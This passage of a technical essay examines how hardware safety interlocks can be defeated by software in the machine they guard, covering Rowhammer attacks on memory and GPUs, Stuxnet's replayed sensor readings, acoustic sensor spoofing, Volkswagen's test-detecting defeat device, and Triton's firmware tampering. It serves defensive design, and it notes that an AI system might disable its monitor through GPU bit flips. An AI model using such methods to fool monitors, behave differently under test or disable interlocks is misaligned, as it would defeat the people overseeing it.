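Memory manufacturers responded with target row refresh, logic inside the chip that checks for rows accessed unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. *Rowhammer*, a review from Intel by Cojocar and Leong (2026), describes the attacks that followed. An attack called TRRespass bypassed this defence in 2020. *GDDRHammer*, a study of graphics memory by Hu, Brown and colleagues, puts the share of DDR4 modules it affected at roughly 30%. DDR5 added error correction inside each memory chip, but in 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich reported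 the first bit flips on a DDR5 device, using an attack called ZenHammer. AMD said it was still assessing the attack. A later attack, Phoenix, also flipped bits on DDR5 despite the built-in correction.

Cojocar and Leong conclude that outsiders can hardly verify a protection that works entirely inside the memory chip, so it should be only one layer among several. This is a serious problem for a safety function, because its owner has to show that it works and could rely only on the manufacturer's claims about this protection.

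### Why error correction fails at three flips

Servers and workstations can add a further layer, ECC, in which extra stored bits let the memory system repair small errors. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in a group and detects two. The simplest code that can do this stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If the memory stores 0000 and some of the bits flip, the outcome depends on which valid pattern is nearest:

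| Flipped bits | Pattern read | Nearest valid pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | 0000 | Correct repair |
| 2 | 0011 | 0000 and 1111, equally near | Error detected but not repaired |
| 3 | 0111 | 1111 | "Repair" to the wrong value |

With three flips, the correction flips the fourth bit, and the system records a successful repair. Real codes use far fewer extra bits but have the same limit. Their valid patterns differ in at least four places, so a pattern with three wrong bits may be only one bit away from a different valid one. Engineers accepted this because random faults very rarely cause three flips in one small group of bits. That reasoning doesn't apply to Rowhammer, which causes many flips close together.

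Kamadan and colleagues demonstrated the first complete attack on DDR4 servers with ECC switched on. They tested 30 modules from one manufacturer, Hynix, and flipped bits in all of them with a laboratory controller and in 24 of them on a server. Intel's error-correcting code often made a wrong repair after only two flips, probably because it is also designed to repair larger faults within one memory chip. An uncorrectable error crashes such a server, but the researchers found a way to search for weak cells without causing one, and they found usable flips within about two and a half hours. They then corrupted a public key that the server used to check signatures, and the server accepted forged messages. An interlock that acts on signed commands, for example to reset itself or raise a limit, would have the same weakness if its key were stored in such memory.

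### Attacks on graphics memory

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to show Rowhammer on the separate memory of a graphics card. They used an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and found only eight flips in the four banks they searched. Those were enough to ruin a neural network, and University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes its accuracy falling sharply from 80%. Nvidia advised customers to switch on ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

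Three stronger attacks followed in the spring of 2026. For GDDRHammer, Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards and found nearly all the A6000s vulnerable, with an average of 129 bit flips per bank. By changing the GPU's page tables, an ordinary program on the card gained access to all of the computer's main memory. GeForge, by Wan and colleagues, also took over the host computer from the GPU. Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) that both attacks need the IOMMU to be off, which is the default BIOS setting. This hardware limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

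The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), worked with the IOMMU on. The attackers first took control of the GPU's page tables and then altered data that the GPU shares with its driver on the main processor. The IOMMU allowed these changes because the GPU needs access to that data for its normal work. The driver trusted the altered data, which gave the attackers a command line with root access. A separate barrier can therefore fail if a trusted program it protects accepts data from the untrusted side.

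In another experiment, Lin and colleagues changed a single instruction in Nvidia's mathematical library and lowered the accuracy of neural networks from as much as 80% to zero. An AI system that shares a GPU with the network monitoring it might disable its monitor this way.

ECC stopped all four of these attacks, but it slows a card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. The GPUBreach researchers found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

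### GPUThor

In *GPUThor*, a paper for the CCS security conference in November 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues overcame ECC by causing far more flips than GPUHammer did. They tested four Nvidia workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. With ECC off, they counted about 73,000 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000, 75,000 on the A4500, 114,000 on the A6000 and 378,000 on the A5000. The paper gives 16 for GPUHammer. The strongest published attack on DDR4 main memory reached about 550,000.

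| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Furthest result | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined a neural network's accuracy | ECC |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Control of the host computer | ECC, or the IOMMU |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU on | ECC |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Access to all of the host's memory | ECC, or the IOMMU |
| GPUThor (2026) | 72,000 to 377,000 | Control of the host, with ECC on | No flips on some other cards and memory types |

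The flip counts come from Lin and colleagues' comparison. Their figure for GDDRHammer corresponds to 95 flips per bank, while Hu and colleagues give 129 in their own abstract. This difference is small compared with the increase to GPUThor's count.

With ECC still off, the researchers found 387 places across the four cards where two bits had flipped within one ECC group, and two places where three had. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. These counts don't show how ECC would have handled the flips. The researchers could switch ECC on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not offer the option.

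On the A6000 with ECC on, they recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one triple flip. The ECC treated the triple flip as a single error and "repaired" it by flipping a fourth bit, as in the four-copy example. That silent error was enough to gain root access to the host computer, even with the IOMMU on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports root access with ECC on for all four cards, but the paper demonstrates it only for the A6000.

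The attackers could also use the double flips. The ECC detected them, but the driver took a moment to stop the programs running on the GPU, and in that time the programs could use the corrupted data. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in places suitable for the attack. With the IOMMU off, the attackers gained root access before the GPU shut down and kept it afterwards. An interlock could fail in the same way if it correctly detected a dangerous state but the machine could still act before the interlock tripped.

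Each uncorrectable error also stops everything on the GPU until someone resets it, and the researchers caused about one an hour. Such a crash should trip a de-energise-to-trip interlock, but it would disable an interlock that has to be working to act.

ECC did slow the attack. The whole attack took about a minute on each card without ECC, but the search for usable flips on the A6000 took four days with ECC on. That delay gives an operator time to notice, but it does not stop software that runs on the same machine for months.

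### Memory types that showed no flips

Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on several other cards. They found no flips in the RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X memory, the A30, which uses HBM2, or some other GDDR6 cards, including the A10 and cards from the newer Ada generation. Nvidia adds HBM2e to the list, according to CyberInsider (2026), and Tom's Hardware reports that the tested cards with GDDR7 withstood the attacks published in the spring.

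HBM is the stacked memory used with the large AI chips in data centres, so these results matter more for AI than those on workstation cards. They are encouraging, but they show only that particular attacks failed on particular cards. The researchers suggest that the unaffected memory may have a different built-in defence that a more sophisticated attack could evade, or may not be vulnerable at all. In 2023, Olgun and colleagues had already measured Rowhammer in HBM2 chips outside a GPU. Lin and colleagues warn that server GPUs such as the A100 use a similar ECC, which a triple flip would defeat. Nobody has yet published such a flip on an A100.

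### Nvidia's advice and the researchers' reply

Nvidia updated its guidance in August 2026, and OSG (2026), a network that pools computers for scientific research, relayed the main points to its members. Nvidia advises operators to switch on ECC and the IOMMU together, use data-centre products where they need more assurance, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share a GPU. Neither ECC alone nor a driver update fully solves the problem.

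The researchers call ECC an insufficient defence and want new hardware. Until that exists, they advise against sharing a GPU between customers who do not trust each other. The Next Web reports that they would also treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress. They concede in the paper that such monitoring has gaps, because a triple flip does not trigger the GPU's replacement of faulty rows and the corrected-error counter largely stops after a few thousand.

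All this advice assumes that the attacker has few privileges and an administrator controls the settings. Here, the adversary is in the administrator's position. ECC and the IOMMU are usually options in the BIOS or driver, so an adversary that can change those options can turn them off. It could also make monitoring software on the same machine give false reports. These measures can protect the controlled system from its users, but they are weak protection for an interlock inside it.

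### Hardware defences

Refresh management is the simplest of the proposed hardware defences. The memory controller gives a busy chip extra time to refresh rows at risk. The standards for DDR5, GDDR6 and HBM3 include it, but Hu and colleagues cite research showing that the memory controllers of processors with DDR5 do not use it. Some cards with GDDR6X do, and Lin and colleagues suggest this may be one reason GPUThor failed on that memory. Cojocar and Leong caution that the chip may lack the resources to identify the rows at risk.

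Per-row activation counting removes that guesswork by giving every row a counter that goes up by one at each activation. When a counter reaches a set value, the chip alerts the memory controller, which pauses normal traffic so that the chip can refresh the neighbouring rows. *Loaded Dice* (2026) reports that two versions of this defence, QPRAC and MOAT, give robust protection even if fewer than 100 activations can flip a bit, far below the thousands that current chips tolerate. These results concern research designs, not memory on sale.

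The drawback is that updating a counter makes every activation take longer. Taneja and Qureshi put the slowdown at about 8.4% even when nobody is attacking, and *CnC-PRAC* (2025) puts it at up to 10%. Another design keeps the counters in a separate part of the chip, which avoids much of the delay but can use over 10% more energy. Counting is optional in DDR5, as is a test mode for checking that the counters work. The test mode partly answers the complaint that outsiders can't verify a memory chip's defences.

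Stronger ECC would raise the number of flips an attacker needs. One type, Chipkill, handles several flips at once better but takes more memory and bandwidth. Intel has a version that scrambles data with a secret key before storing it, so that attackers cannot predict how the correction will behave. Any such code can still handle only a limited number of flips, and GPUThor produced thousands of times as many as GPUHammer within about a year of it.

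Microsoft has gone further than most companies by building a defence called Sigries into the memory controller of its Azure Cobalt 200 processor. Sigries normally tracks busy rows precisely, but when there are too many to track, it switches to refreshing neighbouring rows at random. Taneja and Qureshi calculate that an attacker who exploited this switch could expect a failure in about one second, compared with 13 years if Sigries used random refreshing alone. They had to estimate the settings, because Microsoft has not published them, and they did not attack a real processor. Their explanation is still plausible: each mode is safe if a row starts with no recent activations, but after a switch, a row can already have activations from the previous mode. They propose a replacement that controls both modes together.

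Owners will not always accept the drawbacks of such defences. In *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, Antipov (October 2026) reported that AMD had slowed down DDR5 memory to protect against Rowhammer, and that users had noticed the slowdown although no real incidents had occurred. An interlock rarely needs speed, so it can tolerate slow memory or do without DRAM.

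### Which interlocks are exposed

Like undervolting, Rowhammer gives software that already controls the operating system a new capability only if part of the machine is meant to be protected from that operating system. For example, an interlock might run in a separate virtual machine, with page tables that keep all other software out of its memory. If the interlock's data share DRAM chips with the controlled system, Rowhammer may let the adversary get around those page tables. That would expose the interlock's trip limits, its list of permitted commands, the keys it uses to check those commands, and the bit that records a trip. The GPU attacks show that main memory can be exposed even when the flips occur on a graphics card.

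Memory that checks its contents for tampering, as SGX memory does, offers better protection if a failed check stops the machine at once. A sudden halt is the right response for an interlock that de-energises to trip, though it is a nuisance for ordinary users.

A relay's state is the position of its contact, which depends on a spring and the current in a coil, so there is no memory cell to disturb. Fixed logic is safe for a similar reason. If resistors set the trip limit and the wiring between gates determines what happens when a reading exceeds it, the limit is not stored as charge in DRAM, and changing it would require changing a component.

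A small controller with its own memory falls between these cases. An attacker has to activate rows in the same memory chip as the target, so software on another machine ordinarily cannot flip the controller's bits. In one published exception, Throwhammer, Tatar and colleagues (2018) flipped bits in another computer through a network card that gave remote machines direct access to its memory. An interlock's controller does not need such a connection. Even a relay depends on whatever powers its coil. If a program controls that power by comparing a sensor reading with a limit in the server's memory, one flipped bit in that limit can keep the contact closed.

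## Feeding false readings to the sensors

An interlock with correct logic and intact memory can still fail to trip if it acts on a false reading. Software can change a reading between the sensor and the logic, and the sensor can be disturbed by sound, light or radio waves. A machine can also detect a test and run safely only until the test ends. The readings are then accurate but do not show how the machine normally runs.

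### How Stuxnet hid rising pressure

Stuxnet is malware designed to damage gas centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Each centrifuge spins uranium gas in a thin rotor at about 63,000 revolutions a minute, and 164 of them piped together form a cascade. The gas has to stay at near-vacuum pressure. If the pressure rises, more gas enters the rotors and strains them, and at a high enough pressure the gas turns solid.

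Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructed the attack from the malware's code and from footage of the plant on Iranian television. Iran's centrifuges broke often, so the plant had a Cascade Protection System to keep it running when they failed. When a vibration sensor detected a problem in a centrifuge, valves isolated that centrifuge from the pipes. Isolating several centrifuges in one group raised the pressure in the others, so each group also had an exhaust valve that opened when the pressure passed a limit. The sensors and valves were physical devices, but programmable Siemens controllers connected them, and one controller could serve six cascades.

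The earliest known version of Stuxnet took over these controllers. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013) explains that it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings while the plant was running normally. It then closed valves so that gas could enter a cascade but could hardly leave, and replayed the recording in a loop. The plant's own control program kept running, but it received the recorded readings, and its commands no longer reached the valves. Operators saw normal values on their screens, and those values would not trigger software alarms that relied on them. Langner (2011) had published the replay finding in November 2010, and McDonald and colleagues' employer, the security company Symantec, confirmed it the following February.

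Each exhaust valve had its own small pressure controller, so replaying readings to the main controller did not disable the valves. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet used a data link to change how these small controllers converted a sensor's signal into a pressure, so that they treated any signal as normal. The sensors where gas entered and left the cascade needed the same change, because their abnormal pressure readings would otherwise have closed the feed valves and raised an alarm.

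The exhaust valves were the closest thing at Natanz to a separate interlock. They had their own sensors and logic, but the attack defeated both through a connection meant for configuration. HSE's advice to use smart sensors that can't be set remotely addresses this weakness.

### The attack on rotor speed

A newer version of Stuxnet, from 2009, targeted different controllers, which set the speed of the centrifuges' motors. It sometimes ran the rotors about a third faster than normal and sometimes slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Either could break a rotor, which vibrates strongly as it passes through certain speeds.

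This version did not interfere with the Cascade Protection System. Langner expects that the system would have worked as designed, isolating any centrifuge that broke and releasing the excess pressure. The vibration sensors worked and gave accurate readings, but they warned of a problem only after a rotor had already developed one. A separate speed sensor on each rotor, wired to cut the motor's power above a fixed limit, could have stopped the overspeeding earlier. It would also have needed a lower limit to catch the slowdowns.

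Analysts disagree about how the malware hid the changes in speed. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* reports that the malware recorded normal speeds and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner calls replay during the speed attack a common misconception. He says the malware suspended the controller's normal program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating and any display would have kept showing the old values. The accounts may partly concern different places, since Symantec refers to the software that carried data to the monitoring computer and Langner to the controller's inputs. In both accounts, a screen that got its data from the controller would have shown a steady, normal speed.

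The speed attack also blocked a part of the controller's program that engineers use for urgent responses. Symantec assumes that a safe-shutdown routine might have been there, in which case operators who noticed the problem could not have used it. Nobody has confirmed that the plant's shutdown worked this way, but a stop button that only sends a request to a program has no effect if that program has stopped running.

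It is uncertain how much damage Stuxnet did. McDonald and colleagues could not tell whether the pressure attack succeeded. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* notes that these centrifuges could fail at a rate of ten percent a year even without an attack, and that production of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010. Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by two years, and argues that the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out unnoticed rather than destroy them all at once. Stuxnet is therefore better evidence that software can hide a dangerous state from digital protection than of how much harm followed.

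The attackers got into the plant through the laptops and USB sticks of people with legitimate access, including contractors. The adversary considered here would not have to break in. The attackers also needed very detailed knowledge of the plant, and Langner thinks they must have tested the malware on a working copy of a cascade. An antivirus company in Belarus discovered the newer version in 2010 because of how it behaved on ordinary Windows computers, not because of any sensor at Natanz.

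### Sensors disturbed by sound and radio waves

A sensor can also report a false value without any software altering its data. The best-measured examples involve accelerometers, the small motion sensors in phones, cars and aircraft. An accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass shifts, and the sensor calculates the acceleration from how far the mass moves. Sound waves can also move the mass, causing the sensor to report a false acceleration.

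Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT* (2017), describe the effect with a simple equation:

measured acceleration = true acceleration + A × acceleration caused by sound

A measures how strongly the sound moves the mass. It is largest at the sensor's resonant frequency, the pitch at which the mass swings most easily. A well-designed accelerometer filters out this rapid vibration before producing a reading. But in many models the filter lets some of it through, and the reading swings up and down. In others the amplifier overloads and cuts off the peaks of the signal unevenly, which shifts the reading to a steady false value.

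Trippel and colleagues tested 20 models from five manufacturers. Sound could produce false fluctuating readings in 15 of them and false steady readings in 13. Steady false readings are the greater concern for an interlock, because a constant value within the permitted range looks like normal operation. In tests on complete products, the researchers used a $5 speaker to make a Fitbit count 3,000 false steps an hour, and a music file to control a phone app that steered a toy car.

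These signals came from outside equipment, usually a speaker placed near the sensor. The toy car was an exception, because the phone played the file through its own speaker. The adversary considered here has no equipment outside the machine, so most of these results do not apply to it directly. They matter more for an interlock that also has to withstand intruders or interference from nearby machinery and radio transmitters.

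An attack that works on a sensor on a laboratory bench may fail against a whole machine. Tu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Injected and Delivered* (2018) that earlier work had ignored practical complications, such as small drifts in a device's sampling rate, so few attacks had shown effective control of sensors inside real systems. In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), Tu and others used electromagnetic interference to change the temperature that an infant incubator measured, without setting off its alarms. The interference affected the amplifier behind the sensor, a component that many other types of analogue sensor also have.

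Trippel and colleagues recommend filters and amplifiers with wider operating limits, and also propose two software defences. One takes readings at random moments, so that a regular vibration no longer produces a regular error. The other averages two readings taken half a vibration cycle apart. If the sound adds 3 units to one reading, it subtracts 3 from the other, and the errors cancel. Both defences work against fluctuating readings, but correcting a steady false value requires better hardware. Soundproofing would also help, though it makes the sensor too bulky for many products. Bulk is less of a problem for interlocks, which rarely have to fit inside small devices.

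### The Volkswagen defeat device

US law allows a manufacturer to sell a new car model only if it passes an emissions test, so the test works a little like an interlock. The law also bans defeat devices, which EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* defines as anything that bypasses or disables a required part of a car's emission controls.

Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with a software defeat device, which detected emissions tests and ran the full emission controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. To detect a test, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the US Environmental Protection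 Agency (EPA) violation notice of September 2015, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

The laboratory's instruments worked properly, and Volkswagen did not tamper with them. The mistake was to assume that a car would behave on the road as it had in the laboratory. A standard test is easy to recognise because regulators put every car through the same steps to make the results comparable. A car on a laboratory's rollers follows a published schedule of speeds and hardly needs steering.

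Measurements outside the official test exposed the software. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, to measure diesel cars' emissions in ordinary driving. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the results raised questions about Volkswagen's cars. The EPA and California's regulator demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant only for certification tests. The oldest affected cars were 2009 models, so the software went undetected for about five years. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

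People at Volkswagen chose to evade the test, and the software carried out their decision. Software that can tell when someone is measuring can distort the results without access to the measuring equipment. If engineers test a machine for a week and set its interlock's trip limits according to what they see, software that behaves differently during that week can influence the limits without touching the interlock. An interlock that monitors the machine the whole time it runs is much less exposed, because the software has no unmonitored period in which to behave differently.

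A week after its notice, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks. Varying a test makes it harder to recognise, but software that can read all of a machine's inputs may still find signs of the test. The road measurements avoided this problem because they covered the normal use that regulators cared about.

### A sensor wired only to the interlock

At Natanz, the attackers had taken over the controllers that passed readings to the protection logic. If an interlock has its own sensor, connected by its own cable, software in the controlled system cannot replace the sensor's readings because they never pass through that system.

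The cable can also be made to fail safely. Many industrial sensors send their reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps, with 4 representing the lowest value. If someone cuts the wire, the current drops to zero, which is not a valid reading, and the interlock can trip. A network message has no built-in way to distinguish an old value from a new one, so designers have to add one, for instance with a time stamp and a cryptographic signature. These protect the message only after the sensor signs it.

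Plant operators usually want to see the readings as well. The interlock can send them a copy through a one-way connection, so that the controlled system cannot send anything back. If operators instead connect the sensor to both systems, they need to make sure that the controlled system cannot disturb the signal or change the sensor's calibration. The pressure controllers at Natanz are an example of the calibration risk.

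A private sensor does not help if the attackers can reprogram the interlock itself, as they did with Triton, or if the interlock measures the wrong thing. The vibration sensors at Natanz would have reacted too late to the speed attack even with perfect private cables.

### Voting among several sensors

Safety engineers often use three sensors with two-out-of-three voting, in which the interlock trips when at least two readings exceed the limit. For an upper limit, this gives the same result as comparing the middle reading with the limit. In the following invented example, the true temperature is about 95 degrees and the interlock should trip at 80.

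| Situation | Sensor A | Sensor B | Sensor C | Middle reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings true | 95 | 94 | 96 | 95 | Trip |
| One reading false | 95 | 94 | 60 | 94 | Trip |
| Two readings false | 95 | 61 | 60 | 61 | No trip |
| Software replaces all three | 60 | 61 | 60 | 60 | No trip |

Voting works very well against random faults. If each of three sensors independently gives a wrong reading 1% of the time, at least two are wrong together only about 0.03% of the time. That calculation does not apply when the sensors share a network, because a program that can replace one sensor's messages can usually replace all three just as easily. The sensors may also share a configuration tool, a power supply or a firmware flaw. Three identical sensors on one network therefore offer little more protection against hostile software than a single sensor, and their agreement can give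 operators false confidence.

Langner counts 21 pressure controllers for each cascade at Natanz, but one tactic worked on all of them because they were the same product with the same logic. He also thinks Iran most likely used a version of the Siemens controller with a built-in backup, and he found routines in the malware for dealing with it. In his view, the redundancy in safety systems was never meant to withstand a cyber attack.

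Sensors from different manufacturers are better but do not guarantee protection, because they can share a weakness if they work on the same principle. Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometers. Based on their results, if a designer picked three different models at random from those 20, the chance that at least two could be made to give false steady readings would be roughly 73%. The same sound would not necessarily affect both, because models have different resonant frequencies.

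An interlock is better protected if it measures different physical quantities. On a centrifuge, these could be rotor speed, vibration, gas pressure and motor current. Sound that shakes an accelerometer does not change a current measurement, and a changed pressure calibration does not affect a speed sensor. Each sensor also needs its own cable to the interlock, because otherwise one compromised connection can supply false values for all of them.

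The number of readings an attacker has to falsify also depends on the voting rule. With two-out-of-three voting, the attacker has to falsify two readings to prevent a trip. If any one sensor can cause a trip, the attacker has to falsify all three, but every faulty sensor then stops the machine. Frequent false trips are expensive and tempt staff to bypass the interlock. Tripping on any one sensor suits a computer better than a chemical plant, because a computer is safe when off.

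### Checks against a physical model

Readings from a real machine have to fit together. In a cascade, for example, gas that enters must either leave or build up:

rate of build-up = gas entering − gas leaving

For example, if 10 grams of gas enter each minute and 10 leave, the pressure stays steady. If valves block the outlets, the same inflow adds 10 grams a minute and the pressure must rise. A program that receives readings of inflow, no outflow and constant pressure can detect that at least one of them is false.

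This kind of check makes an attack harder because changing one quantity affects others, so the makers of Stuxnet had to deal with the sensors at the inlet and outlets as well as those in the cascade. However, the check would not have found a contradiction among the replayed values, because they were all real readings from the same few seconds of normal operation.

The replay had another weakness, which was that its 21-second recording repeated exactly, whereas real readings contain small random variations. A program that looked for such repetition could have detected the loop, but it would have had to run somewhere other than the infected controllers, and nothing suggests that the plant had such a program. This test also catches only exact repetition, so passing it would not prove that readings are current.

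Even when sensors are accurate, a check against a physical model has to tolerate some disagreement, because machines age, sensors drift and no model is exact. An attacker can hide small changes within that tolerance. If an adversary knows the model and controls every input to it, consistent readings are very weak evidence that the machine is running normally. The check becomes much stronger when at least one input comes from a sensor that the controlled system cannot influence. In the cascade, a single independent pressure gauge would have contradicted the replayed values.

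### Measuring from outside the machine

The simplest sign of the speed attack was probably noise. Langner argues that staff at Natanz should have been able to hear 164 or more centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again, if they had taken off their ear protection in the hall. The sound reached them without passing through a controller, but it was not an interlock, because someone had to hear the change and know what it meant.

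A fixed instrument can do the same job more reliably. A microphone outside a centrifuge, an exhaust analyser carried in a car or a meter on a server's power cable measures an effect that the machine unavoidably produces. Software can make a server report a false power figure, but this does not change the current that an outside meter measures.

A computer can still change its behavior by doing little work while someone is watching, and an outside meter will then correctly show low power. The Volkswagen case had the same problem. Continuous measurement solves it only if the measured quantity is closely tied to the danger. Rotor speed is a good condition for a centrifuge interlock because excessive speed breaks the rotor. A computer's power draw shows roughly how hard it is working, but harmful and harmless programs can draw the same power. An interlock that measures continuously can reliably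 hold a computer below a power or temperature limit, but no outside instrument can yet determine from the current alone whether the running program should be stopped.

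## Safety devices that run code

An interlock with its own accurate sensors can still fail if software can reprogram it. Many industrial interlocks are now programmable safety controllers, small computers that read sensors, run a program and switch the outputs that let a plant operate. Anyone who can change the program can change when the interlock trips. Manufacturers therefore restrict changes, often with a key switch on the controller.

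The maintenance magazine Efficient Plant (2024) describes the usual positions of a controller's key. Nobody can modify the controller, on site or over a network, while the key is in the Run position, but an engineer can when it is in Program. Many controllers also have a Remote position, which usually lets a programmer change the device's status from elsewhere.

How much the key protects depends on what it is connected to. It can be part of the circuit that writes to the controller's memory, so that turning it to Run breaks the circuit and no program can close it again. Or it can be only an input to the controller's firmware, the built-in software that operates the device, which rejects changes while the key is in Run. Both designs look the same from the front and behave the same in normal operation, but the second stops working once someone has altered the firmware, as happened at a petrochemical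 plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017.

### Triton

Triton, also called TRISIS or HatMan, is malware written for Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. In *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, written for the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) describe it as the first publicly reported malware to target an industrial shutdown system.

The attackers had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. They moved from the office network into the plant's control network and then to the safety controllers, which the company had not properly separated from the rest. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that the key switch was in the programming position while the plant was running. Once the attackers controlled a computer on the safety network, they could use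 it to load their own program onto the controllers.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) recounts that attackers used Triton in June 2017 and again in August. Bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically entered a safe state. The team supporting the safety system did not at first suspect an attack. The company called in security specialists only after repeated failures, and the specialists found the intruders. The plant lost production and money but suffered no physical damage. The attackers later got back into one of the plant's file servers to find out how the plant had responded.

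The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute, and in March 2022 it unsealed an indictment against one of the institute's programmers.

The shutdown is good evidence for fail-safe design, because the controllers stopped the plant when their own checks failed, but it is weak evidence that they would have stopped a better version of the malware. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that a copy with the known bugs fixed could run whatever code the testers chose on a controller.

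Disabling a safety system does no harm by itself, because the plant keeps running normally until something else goes wrong. CISA thinks the attackers had very likely developed a second tool to disrupt the plant's ordinary controls at the same time, though nobody has publicly identified one. Dragos considered physical damage much harder to cause than a shutdown, because causing damage takes detailed knowledge of the process and other protections may still work. Those difficulties would matter less to the adversary considered here, which already controls the machine and would only have to defeat the interlock.

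### What the key protected

ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, explains in its report on the malware, *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), that nobody can program a Triconex controller while its key is in Run or Remote. The attackers therefore needed the key to be in Program when they first loaded the malware. The government's later report, from CISA, adds that the malware then altered the firmware, after which the controller accepted the attackers' commands in every key position.

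| Key position | With the original firmware | With the altered firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Run or Remote | The controller rejects new programs | The controller accepts the attackers' commands |
| Program | The controller accepts new programs | The controller accepts the attackers' commands |

Turning the key to Run would have kept this malware out, but turning it after the infection would have given the staff false confidence without stopping the malware. The firmware must have been enforcing the key's position, because a key that physically broke the write circuit would have blocked writes whatever the firmware did.

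Besides the key, another barrier failed, one that should stop ordinary programs on the controller from changing its firmware even when an engineer has loaded them properly. SecurityWeek reported that Schneider Electric at first said it had no evidence that the malware exploited a vulnerability in its products, and Dragos agreed. CISA later identified a previously unknown flaw in firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4, which the malware used to get past this restriction.

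The Triconex controller also has three processors that run the same logic and vote on every output. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. Like voting among sensors, this protects against a random fault but not against a malicious program that all three run. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Triton* (2019), an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack methods, the malware disabled a self-check that compared the firmware in the controller's working memory with the stored original.

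The malware could not change the stored copy of the original firmware, which was in a type of chip that software cannot rewrite, so a full reset would have restored the proper firmware. This was the controller's only protection that did not depend on software behaving correctly.

### The maker's response

Schneider Electric advised its customers to put safety controllers on isolated networks and in locked cabinets, and never to connect the programming terminals to any other network. It also told them to remove each controller's key and set up an alarm for whenever a controller was in Program mode. The company offered to examine data from customers' controllers. According to an ICS-CERT advisory, each customer would receive a report on every controller, with steps for removing the malware if necessary. In June 2018 Schneider Electric released firmware version 11.3, which fixed the flaw. The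 FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use.

The advice to keep the key in Run is not always easy to follow. ICS-CERT acknowledges that some plants have to reprogram their safety systems fairly often, so they can rarely leave the key there permanently. According to Efficient Plant, staff also routinely leave it in Program or Remote for convenience. The problem persists, and a 2026 warning from several US agencies, reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *CISA Alert Code*, includes an instruction to put the physical mode switch on Rockwell Automation controllers in the run position.

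Dragos' *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* recommends monitoring the key's position. Monitoring would have alerted the Saudi plant that its controllers were exposed before the attack. But if the alarm relies on the controller to report the position, altered firmware could report Run when the key is in Program. A second contact on the switch, wired straight to a lamp or siren, avoids this problem.

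### The MacBook camera light

The light beside a laptop's camera warns the user rather than stopping the machine, but it raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In the 2008 school year, a Pennsylvania school district gave its students MacBooks with remote administration software. Over 18 months, officials took more than 30,000 pictures through the cameras. The first sign of this was a green light that came on briefly with every picture. The light worked as intended, and many people assumed that software could not disable it. Even on forums where hackers discussed webcam spying, some members said the light was built into the hardware and nobody could disable it.

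*iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) showed that the cameras in some Apple computers could record with the light off. Each camera contained an image sensor and a small processor that communicated with the computer. One wire from the processor told the sensor when to go on standby, and Apple's designers had connected the light to the same wire, so that the light went off when the sensor went on standby and came on when it woke. This design seemed to prevent recording with the light off, because turning off the light would also stop the sensor.

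The weakness was a setting that made the sensor ignore the standby signal. With that setting changed, the wire still carried the signal as designed, but it controlled only the light. The camera's processor could change the setting, and any ordinary program on the computer could replace the processor's firmware. This let Brocker and Checkoway record video with the light off, without physical access or administrator privileges.

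The vulnerable cameras were the first generation that Apple built into its computers. Apple used them in the iMac G5 and in early Intel-based iMacs, MacBooks and MacBook Pros until roughly 2008. Brocker and Checkoway did not say whether later models were vulnerable.

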